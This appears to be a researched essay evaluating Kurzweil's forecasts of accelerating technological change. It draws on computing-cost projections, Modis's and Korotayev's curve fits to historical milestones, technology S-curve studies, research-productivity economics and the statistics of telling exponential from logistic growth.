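At Epoch's rate, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 8-bit operations per second between about 2035 and 2037, depending on whether the projection starts from the best chip or the average one. This is twelve to fourteen years later than Kurzweil forecast. The delay is longer for his later dates. At the present rate, $1,000 would not buy the computing power of all human brains until the early 2090s, while he forecast about 2049.

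Companies can reach a given amount of computing power sooner by paying more. At late-2025 prices, enough AI chips to match one human brain, by Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, cost between $45,000 and $115,000, which is trivial for a large firm. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in computing has therefore come from bigger budgets, which can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

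### How far off should a forecast be?

Kurzweil published a single curve with no range of error. He argued that mistakes of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by only a few years, which is true if his growth rate is right. A hundredfold error shifts the dates by about six years on his curve, but by eleven years when computing takes 1.7 years to double.

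Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how quickly such errors should grow. They placed themselves in the past, forecast the costs of 53 technologies and compared the forecasts with what happened. In their model, y is the logarithm of cost and follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's random shock. The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. In a standard regression on a trend line, by comparison, a bad year leaves no mark on the next. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and a forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has the variance:

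K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. Suppose K is 0.2, so that a typical shock moves the cost by about 20%. A forecaster with a century of data who looks 22 years ahead, as Kurzweil did in 2001, should expect to be wrong by a factor of about 2.8. With only ten years of data, the factor is 5.4. Positively correlated shocks make the errors larger, and Farmer and Lafond allow for that in a fuller version. A typical shock would have to be much larger than 20% for chance to plausibly explain a hundredfold miss.

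A simpler forecast, the popular version of Moore's law with a doubling every eighteen months, would have been much more accurate. Kurzweil's curve gives about 4.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2001. Doubling that every eighteen months gives 1.2 × 10^14 in 2023, within the range of the chips in the table. Doubling it every year would have given 1.9 × 10^16 and missed as badly as the double exponential did. Kurzweil's error was to treat the exceptional growth of the 1990s as the minimum for the decades that followed.

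The most common alternative to forecasting by date is *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2013 and found that Wright's law made slightly better forecasts than the date-based Moore's law, according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one law errs badly, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

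Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, because production then grows by the same percentage each year. Under Moore's law, computing would keep getting cheaper even if demand for chips stalled, whereas Wright's law implies that progress would slow along with production.

Neither law guarantees improvement. Farmer and Lafond note that solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. They suggest that a steady exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of fifty years or less.

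### Did three-dimensional chips become the sixth paradigm?

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the "obvious" successor to Moore's law was circuits built in three dimensions, as the brain is. He expected the change during the 2010s and thought carbon nanotubes were a promising material. In 2012 he said the change was under way, citing stacked chips in memory, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices.

Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, and AI processors depend on it. But the leading processors still do most of their calculating in a single layer of silicon transistors, in large part because of heat. As one commenter on the LessWrong post objects, stacking more transistors does not make each of them more efficient, so most would have to stay switched off most of the time.

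Heat also helps explain why growth slowed. In Kurzweil's account of Moore's law, engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip every two years and the circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power doubled every year. Clock speeds stopped rising in this way in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer shed the extra heat, and this ended one of the two sources of growth. Chipmakers continued to shrink transistors, but with ever more research effort. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years until 2000 and only every 2.5 years by 2015.

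Designers recovered some of the lost growth by having many simple processors work in parallel and by lowering the precision of each operation. Neural networks suit both methods, but many other programs gain little from them. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Growth in peak operations per dollar therefore overstates progress on any task that spends much of its time waiting for data.

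Whether AI chips are a sixth paradigm depends on the definition. Kurzweil distinguished the first five by their switching component, from relays to integrated circuits, and by that standard AI chips still belong to the fifth. If a new chip design counts as a paradigm, the sixth has arrived. But then the microprocessor and several later designs should count too, and it becomes hard to say what would show that a successor had failed to appear.

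## Is the pace of major change in history speeding up or levelling off?

Kurzweil draws on computing, but he also argues that major changes of every kind, from the first cells to the Internet, have come faster and faster. His evidence is lists of turning points in history, which do get closer together towards the present. But people who fit curves to these lists disagree about what happens next. On one fit, the pace of change should have become infinite in the early 2020s, and on another it is peaking about now. The lists are too subjective, and include too few recent events, to show whether a lasting slowdown has begun.

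### 302 events and 28 milestones

Most of the data come from Modis (2002), a critic of Kurzweil. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he collected thirteen lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and humanity, with 302 dates in total. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline, a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer and one of his own. Modis grouped the dates into time intervals that are longer further back in history, and used the peak of each cluster to date a single "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. The last one covers both the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and he dated it to 1995.

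To measure how much each milestone changed, he started from a definition:

importance = change × years until the next milestone

The reasoning is that a milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, since each was among the most important events of all time. This gives:

change = constant / years until the next milestone

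If the constant is 1, the Industrial Revolution scores 1/123, or 0.008, because the next milestone came 123 years later. The cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, dated to 1950, scores 1/45, or 0.022. The Internet had no score in 2002 because nobody knew when the next milestone would come, so only 27 of the 28 milestones had scores.

Kurzweil charted the same milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that paradigm shifts are accelerating. Their rate does increase, but far more slowly than the doubling every ten years that he claims. Between the milestones of 1777 and 1950, it rose from one per 123 years to one per 45 years, doubling about every 120 years. Doubling every decade would have raised the rate more than 100,000-fold over that period.

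### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted two curves to the scores. The first is an exponential, on which each score is about 2.1 times the last. The second is the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then peaks and falls.

"Exponential" is misleading here because the horizontal axis counts milestones, not years. In calendar time, the growth is hyperbolic because each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. In his 2012 critique of Kurzweil, Modis calculated that the exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change soon after 2022. (The gaps in his table add up to about 2021.) The logistic put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, with ever longer waits after that.

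The parameters he published in 2002 give these gaps for the latest milestones:

| Milestone | Date | Actual years to the next | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 1900 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 | 29 | 42 |
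| Internet, human genome | 1995 | unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

The exponential is closer for the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, but the logistic is much closer for 1950. The case for a slowdown therefore depended heavily on the gap between 1950 and the next milestone. If Modis had chosen the personal computers of the late 1970s as that next milestone, the point for 1950 would have fallen on the exponential.

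He reported confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one he found if that curve were true, not the chance that the curve is right, so the data ruled out neither. The figures also depend on the error margins, and he assigned an average margin "arbitrarily" where a cluster contained only one event, as in the twentieth century.

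By 2012, Modis himself called the better fit a weak argument and relied more on what had happened since. He saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. He counted three missing milestones in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), an update of the original study, and five in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk.

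This is good evidence against that particular exponential, since change has not become infinite. It is weaker evidence for the logistic, because many other curves would have passed the same test, including a constant rate of one milestone every forty years.

### AI arrives ten years early

Modis had suggested that the next milestone on the logistic curve, due in 2033, might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Five years later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) decided that AI had already become a milestone in 2023. He condensed 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked, into a new list of 14 milestones that starts with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago.

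The gap after the Internet was 28 years, which is closer to the logistic's prediction of 38 than to the exponential's 13. But the logistic's ten-year error is more serious than it looks, because the gap between milestones on the 2002 logistic curve never falls below about 37 years, even at the peak. A 28-year gap gives a score a third higher than the curve's maximum.

In the new fit, the peak moves from about 1990 to about 2016, and the ceiling, which is the total of all past and future change, rises by 41%. Some of the difference comes from the revised list, but Modis says dropping the early milestones hardly affects the fit. The peak moved about 26 years later when one new milestone arrived, so the forecast does not locate it very well.

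| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential, old list | Logistic, old list | Logistic, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 | 2251–2310 |

The ranges in the last column come from two fits, one to all 128 events and one to the 56 that appear at least twice in the data.

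Every gap on the 2025 list is shorter than the one before it, from the 433,000 years after fire to the 28 years after the Internet. Milestones are still coming more often, so the decline is only a forecast. The fitted curve bends because the gaps have been shrinking by less. They more than halved from 311 years to 127 and again to 55, but then fell only to 44 and 28. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) describes this as a recent slowing. He places AI at the end of the maximum and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, probably in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He also presents the method more cautiously than before, as a rough guide rather than a precise measurement.

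If another milestone as important as AI arrived well before 2050, that would be evidence against the new curve, but what counts as a new milestone is a matter of judgment. If machines surpass people at most intellectual work in the 2030s, one historian could treat this as part of the 2023 milestone and see a slowdown, while another could call it a new milestone and see acceleration.

The argument for a peak also draws on an analogy with physics. When cream mixes into coffee, disorder (entropy) keeps rising, but the pattern is simple at the start, intricate halfway through and simple again at the end. Modis defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve. But the coffee cup is a closed system, while the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so the analogy may not hold. Even if it does, it doesn't show when the peak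 will come.

This definition also changes the forecast without any new data. In 2002 the scores measured additions to complexity, so falling scores meant complexity would keep growing, but more slowly. In the later papers the scores measure complexity itself, so the same falling curve means society will become less complex.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow researcher who studies long-run history, fitted a hyperbola to the milestones directly. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used the series as Kurzweil had printed it. He followed the physicist Alexander Panov in turning each gap into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. He then searched for the singular date that gave the best fit, and found:

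milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The equation gives about one milestone per century around 1829, 200 years before the singular date of 2029, and one per millennium around the year 29. Each gap between milestones is roughly half the time remaining until 2029. The equation's R² is 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. An exponential in calendar time fits much worse, so Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil mistook a hyperbola he had published for an exponential.

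Panov had compiled his own list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life onwards. He and Modis worked independently and had no source in common, and for long stretches their lists barely match. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. Yet Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, obtained almost the same equation from Panov's series:

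milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Korotayev takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in four billion years of evolution. He reads the singular date, 2027 or 2029, as a sign of an inflection point after which change slows down for the long term, and he does not expect the pace of change to become infinite then. World population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then departed from it, and he thinks the pace of major change has begun to do the same. Panov's own method had given a singular date of 2004, and Panov later studied the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

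If the first equation had continued to hold, the milestones after the Internet would have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Modis lists only one, in 2023, so the hyperbola has probably already stopped fitting his list. This supports Korotayev's view that the old pattern had to end, but not his view that the pace will then fall. A hyperbola has no inflection point and gives no information about what replaces it, so the pace could instead settle at a high level or keep rising more gently.

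### Why most lists would give this result

The close fits are less impressive than they look because the method almost guarantees them. The time from one milestone to the next cannot exceed the age of the earlier one. If 28 milestones run from 15 billion years ago to five years ago, each must on average be about 2.2 times as old as the next. Older milestones therefore tend to have longer gaps after them, whichever events are chosen. The same kind of fit to 28 events placed at random on a logarithmic time scale of this length would typically have an R² of about 0.97.

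Modis's procedure makes the spacing more regular still, because he chose logarithmic buckets so that each would contain one cluster. The similar singular dates are not very surprising either, since they depend heavily on the last few gaps. Panov's final gap lasts 41 years, from 1950 to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The equation fitted to his series puts the singular date about 75 years after the start of a gap that long, in the mid-2020s. Two people who finish such lists at about the same time will tend to get singular dates a few decades later.

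Memory could produce the same pattern, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis concedes that this "by itself would suffice" to explain the crowding of milestones. He recalls being told that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether anyone in a thousand years will know what either was. His own 2025 list puts social media in the same milestone as AI.

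Modis later answered that the fit depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten one of the greatest events of the past 500 years. That is a fair reply about forgetting, but people may also divide the recent past more finely. A future historian could merge the transistor, the Internet and AI into one computer revolution, dated to around 1990. The gap after 1900 would then be about 90 years, compared with 123 after the Industrial Revolution, and most of the recent acceleration would disappear. The reply also makes the shortage of data more obvious, since six milestones give only five gaps for fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters.

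The assumption of equal importance causes a different problem. Each milestone's score depends only on the gap before the next one, so rising scores show only that the gaps got shorter. Nobody has separately measured how much each milestone changed the world. The domestication of fire scores about 15,000 times lower than the Internet because the next milestone took so long to come. When AI came ten years early, the Internet's score rose by a third, although nothing about the Internet of 1995 had changed.

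The lists are weakest for the twentieth century, where the curves differ most. Modis found that only one of the twelve lists by other people, Sagan's, covered that century, and its dates were too coarse. He added his own list partly to fill that gap, so the milestones of 1900, 1950 and 1995 depend heavily on his judgement. He also admits that he supplied the dates for Boyer's list, and that one source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

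### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

Modis also has an argument for a slowdown that does not depend on the milestones. He agrees with Kurzweil that new S-curves take over from old ones, but argues that the whole series forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. For example, the discovery of the stable elements levelled off after four waves over three centuries, and railway building in Italy levelled off after three waves.

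In Modis's model, the life cycles of the smaller curves lengthen until the larger curve reaches half its ceiling, and then shorten. When the larger curve is 80% saturated, a life cycle is 41% as long as the longest one, and at 87% saturation it is 30% as long. Modis imagines a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis uses the same rule to forecast the end of particular products, such as Windows.

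Kurzweil takes shorter life cycles as a sign of acceleration, while Modis draws the opposite conclusion. Comparing how much each paradigm improves performance could show who is right. Suppose successive paradigms last 20, 14 and 8 years. If each multiplies performance by 1,000, the doubling time falls from 2 years to 1.4 and then 0.8, as Kurzweil would expect. In Modis's model, as life cycles shorten in the same way, performance rises from 50% of its ceiling to 69% and then 80%, improvements of only 37% and 17%.

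Computing passes Kurzweil's version of this test for most of the twentieth century. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each improved performance per dollar a hundredfold or more, far more than a technology near its ceiling could. Nobody can run the test on the milestones, because it requires an independent measure of each step's importance, and Modis assumes that all the steps are equally important.

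The two arguments for a slowdown are also hard to reconcile. In the nested model, life cycles are longest when overall growth is fastest, whereas in the milestone fit, the gaps between milestones are shortest then. If the worker's rule applied to milestones, the fall in gaps from 433,000 years to 28 would mean that history was almost completely saturated, but Modis's fit puts it at about the halfway point. He could reply that milestones are not the smaller S-curves of the nested model, but then that model would not support the milestone forecast.

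### What Kurzweil and Vinge replied

Kurzweil and Vinge both replied to Modis's 2012 critique. Kurzweil objected that most of its examples, such as economic output, car deaths and nuclear power, were not information technologies and had nothing to do with his law. He also distinguished the basic measures of a technology from figures that are bound to saturate. The number of Internet users, for example, must level off because the number of people is limited, so he considered bits per dollar the right measure of communication. He favoured price-performance over transistors per chip because it covers every paradigm rather than just one.

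This answers many of the examples, but it also weakens Kurzweil's own case. Agriculture and the steam engine can't be measured in calculations per dollar, yet both are among the milestones he charted in his book. If the law covers only the basic measures of information technology, those charts are not evidence for it, but if it covers technological change in general, he can't dismiss economic output so easily.

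He called the idea of a larger S-curve irrelevant because computing had already gone through a series of paradigms, but that doesn't show that the series has no ceiling. His better answer was an estimate that physics allows a further improvement of trillions of times, about as much as computing had already achieved. If so, computing in 2012 was at roughly a trillionth of its ceiling, where a logistic curve is practically indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis expected demand to run out long before computing reached any physical limit, as it had for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. The growth of spending on AI computing since then counts against his prediction.

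Vinge admired the "cosmic reach" of the analysis but was less concerned with the shape of the curve. For him, the critical question was how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A curve can pass the required level before it flattens. For example, if the curve's ceiling is 100, superhuman intelligence arrives while growth is still speeding up if it requires 30, but never arrives on that curve if it requires 150, however fast the early growth was.

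Milestone dates don't show where the ceiling is or what level superhuman machines would require. A peak in the pace of change would not rule them out, since on the 2025 fit nearly as much change lies ahead as has taken place since people domesticated fire.

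## Does a new technology take over whenever an old one stalls?

New technologies often take over from old ones, but not reliably enough to support a law. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil states as a rule that a new paradigm takes over when an old one approaches its natural limit. Studies of other industries show that some technologies recover after stalling, some lose their market while still improving, and some have no successor because nobody will pay for one. When successors keep coming, each advance tends to take more research than the last.

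### Stalls that were not limits

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, made the S-curve a management tool. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), he advised companies to switch technologies when the established one began to yield less for each dollar of research. Foster plotted performance against effort, whereas Kurzweil plots it against time. If effort grows fast enough, a technology that is flattening on Foster's graph can still look exponential on Kurzweil's.

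Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business scholar, tested the advice on disk drives in two papers. The heads that read and wrote the data improved along S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some manufacturers got far more out of the old ferrite heads than rivals who had already moved to a newer type. Christensen concluded that predicting a stall could cause one, because a firm that expects no more progress stops working for it.

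His second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers used new designs for the whole drive, rather than better components, to beat established firms. Their smaller drives held less data at first and sold to makers of smaller computers. These drives later displaced larger ones that were still improving.

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies from four markets, marketing researchers Sood and Tellis found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, while others never did. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated and lost the lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it after almost 20 years.

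Some of this jumpiness arises because the series tracks the best product on sale, so it can rise only when a company launches something better, even if laboratories make steady progress between launches. But the reversals are still a problem for Kurzweil's rule, because an observer in the middle of a stall can't tell whether the technology has paused or reached its limit.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, including printers, monitors and car batteries. In their exponential fits, the median technology doubled its performance about every five years. Only optical fibre and wireless data transfer came close to the eighteen-month doubling in the popular version of Moore's law. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double, compared with 13 under an industry rule of thumb.

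They also predicted the last five years of each series from the earlier data. Standard exponential curves had a median error of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.24 for assuming no improvement and 0.20 for a model of irregular steps and waits.

In Kurzweil's favour, technologies that appeared later tended to improve faster. But many of them were digital, and technologies in the same market tended to improve at similar rates, so the trend may partly reflect differences between young and old markets. The sample can't show how often successors fail to appear, because the researchers chose markets with a variety of competing technologies.

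### Lighting: five technologies and one human eye

Lighting is a good case for Kurzweil because successors kept appearing for more than a century. The table gives Sood and colleagues' estimates of light output per watt.

| Technology | Introduced | Typical improvement | Typical wait between improvements | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 1879 | 12% | 20 years | 2% |
| Arc discharge | 1908 | 11% | 10 years | 3% |
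| Gas discharge | 1932 | 31% | 14 years | 2% |
| LED | 1965 | 40% | 4 years | 13% |
| Microwave discharge | 1989 | 40% | 7 years | 1% |

LEDs improved much faster than any earlier lighting technology, but they started as dim indicator lights and took about four decades to become practical for lighting a room. The microwave lamp, the newest entrant, never took over. Edison's early bulbs gave two or three lumens per watt, and good LED lamps now give 150 to 200. Efficiency therefore doubled about six times in 140 years, or once every 23 years, which is growth of only about 3% a year even with an unbroken series of successors.

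Lamp efficiency is also close to its physical limit. A lamp that turned all its electricity into white light would give roughly 250 to 370 lumens per watt. The exact figure depends on the quality of the white, because the human eye is most sensitive to green light. Efficiency can therefore double at most about once more, whatever technology comes next. Buyers also have less reason to want that doubling. Replacing a 60-watt bulb with an 8-watt LED saves 52 watts, but doubling the LED's efficiency would save only another four.

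### The airspeed record: a limit set by customers

Aircraft got faster through a similar succession. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about forecasting, describes three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. The first official record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. A propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and jets took over after the war. The American SR-71 spy plane set the current record of 3,530 km/h in 1976.

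Aircraft's top speed doubled about every eight years up to 1939 and about every seventeen years from then to 1976. Jets raised the limit on speed, but not by enough to keep up the earlier pace.

The essay identifies ramjets as the last technology, with a limit of about 3,500 km/h, and attributes the absence of a successor to a lack of economic or regulatory will. The second point matters more because faster flight was already possible. In 1967 the X-15, a piloted rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at more than 7,200 km/h. It did not count for the official record, which requires an aircraft to take off under its own power.

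Flying faster is expensive because air resistance and heating rise steeply with speed, but customers decided how much speed was worth paying for. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003 but never recovered its development cost. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of noise. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s.

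Kurzweil could set aeroplanes aside, as he did most of Modis's examples, because they are not information technology. Computing does have advantages over aeroplanes, since buyers keep finding uses for more of it and its physical limits are much further away. But these advantages are specific to computing, and anyone who bases a forecast on them has to show that they will last and account for the cost of each further improvement.

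### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Their main example was the brain, where each answer adds to what remains to be explained. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

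AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen's argument that there are three ways to get the software for human-level AI. Researchers could understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without understanding it, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the first was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science, and saw no sign that one was coming.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. His main scientific reply was that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome has to contain it. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of them for the brain. Much of the brain's apparent complexity must then come from repeating a few patterns many times.

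That limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, especially when growth and experience shape the result. Evidence from other fields also supports Allen. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, inventors make their first invention later in life and work in larger teams, presumably because they have more to learn first.

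Allen's conclusion about AI has held up less well than his idea of a complexity brake. Engineers took the third route and trained large neural networks on text, images and code, without a detailed theory of the brain or a full understanding of the networks. Slow progress on one route did not prevent fast progress on another, which is how Kurzweil expects paradigms to work.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

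Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put numbers on the rising cost. They divide economic or technical growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Under Moore's law, chip density grew at a roughly constant rate from the early 1970s to 2014, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor. Each doubling of chip density required about 14% more researchers than the one before.

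This adds to the evidence against Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop breeding, medicine and the US economy as a whole, where research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. A 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by the science and economics blog Nintil, applied the same method to China and Germany and found a decline there too.

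The chip figures cover only one of Kurzweil's paradigms, the integrated circuit, and he would expect its returns to fall as it matured. A successor could offer easy early gains and bring the effort needed back down. The figures for the whole economy are a bigger problem for him because they cover many technologies, including new ones that should have made up for the decline of the old.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft, questions the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers (the draft's figure). Measured by density added, each researcher had become over a million times more productive. That is a good reason not to say that researchers have got worse at their jobs, but Kurzweil's claim concerns exponential growth, so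 the relevant measure here is how many researchers each further doubling takes.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues. It starts from the same puzzle, that research spending by US firms has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. Bloom and colleagues infer from such figures that research yields fewer ideas. Fort and colleagues measure ideas separately, by matching patents to census records of all private US firms with employees.

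Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that spent 10% more on research tended to obtain about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. Growth in a firm's patents was still associated with growth in its sales per worker. The decline was in the growth that patents and the other measured factors did not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies are better at keeping rivals out.

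The study also shows why research on a single industry can mislead. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66%. Research on manufacturing alone would have missed most of the later breakthroughs.

But patents can differ in how much progress they represent. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage improvements in performance, so both studies can be right if each patent now brings a smaller improvement. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented, and that more patents each year need not make the total stock grow faster. They find a steady link between patents and sales, which is some evidence against a fall in quality, though it can't separate an invention's value from a growing firm's other strengths.

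Other economists have offered different explanations. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that average productivity falls temporarily when research expands and draws in people with less talent for it. The cause matters for long forecasts because governments can address weak competition but not a shortage of discoveries. It matters less for the next doubling because, under every explanation, research has increased while growth has stayed about the same.

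An older and much weaker argument for decline is based on the number of innovations per person. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a published chronology and divided them by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

Kurzweil called Huebner's list arbitrary, though the same complaint applies equally to his own milestones. The futurist John Smart objected that much innovation now happens inside machines and software, where historians tend to miss it. Dividing by population also hides the total. A yearly rate of seven innovations per billion people meant about four innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. Even if Huebner's list is sound, it shows innovations per head falling while the world's total rose greatly.

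### What happens when effort stops growing

As Charles Jones's growth model implies, rising costs are compatible with exponential progress as long as effort grows exponentially too. Bloom and colleagues use a version of that model, in which a technology's performance A depends on research effort H:

growth rate of A = δ × H × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant and β measures how quickly gains get harder. For performance to grow at a constant rate, effort must grow β times as fast as performance. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and effort by about 7% (both logarithmic rates), so β was about 0.2.

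If effort then stays constant, and A starts at 1 with a growth rate of g, the solution is:

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

With the figures for chips, this is (1 + 0.07t)^5, where t is in years. The table compares it with continued growth in effort.

| Years from the start | Performance if effort doubles every ten years | Performance if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 80 |
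| 50 | 34 million | 1,800 |

With constant effort, the doubling time lengthens from two years to nearly five after two decades, and to about nine after five decades. Progress never stops, and no physical limit is involved. An observer might take many years to notice that the curve had changed.

Research effort can grow faster than the economy for a long time by taking a larger share of it. If a field's research starts at a thousandth of the economy and grows by 7% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it would take up the whole economy after about 170 years. In practice, investors would give up much sooner. Once the share stops rising, the number of human researchers can grow only as fast as the population. With β at 0.2 and a population growing by 1% a year, performance would eventually grow by 5% a year, doubling every 14 years. With a constant population, performance would follow the last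 column of the table, unless machines could take over enough of the research to keep effort growing.

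## Can the data show in advance where a curve will bend?

The data usually can't show in advance where a curve will bend. Early data can establish how fast something is growing, but a ceiling has almost no effect on the numbers until growth has covered a good part of the distance to it. Curves fitted before then tend to put the bend too early and too low.

### The gap between an exponential and its S-curve

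A logistic curve with ceiling M, midpoint t₀ and growth rate a has the formula:

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = M·e^(a(t − t₀)). If p is the saturation, X/M, then e^(a(t − t₀)) equals p/(1 − p), so E/X = 1/(1 − p). The exponential therefore exceeds the logistic by:

E/X − 1 = p/(1 − p)

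An exponential exceeds the logistic curve it initially tracks by 5% when the logistic has reached 5% of its ceiling, by 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and by 100% at the midpoint. Modis tabulates the same percentages in his 2012 critique and considers 15% enough to tell the two curves apart.

The data would be enough to detect the bend if forecasters knew the matching exponential, but they have to estimate it from the same data. An exponential with a slightly lower growth rate accounts for most of the bend. Suppose someone measures the logistic curve from the first section, which starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100 and at first doubles every ten years. They take one reading a year, with independent random errors of about 10%, and fit both a logistic curve and an exponential to the readings.

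| Saturation when the data end | Years of data | Excess of the matching exponential | Average miss of the best-fitting exponential | Ceilings that fit the data (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 5% | 0.3% | 10 to no upper limit |
| 13% | 39 | 15% | 1.2% | 34 to no upper limit |
| 30% | 54 | 43% | 4% | 65 to 235 |
| 50% | 66 | 100% | 8% | 82 to 131 |

The ranges are for data centred on the true curve. At 13% saturation, the best-fitting exponential doubles every 10.5 years instead of every ten and differs from the S-curve by only about 1%, well within the errors in the data. By year 100, that exponential reaches about 770, while the S-curve reaches 91. At 30% saturation, the data will usually rule out an exponential, but the highest ceiling that fits is still more than three times the lowest.

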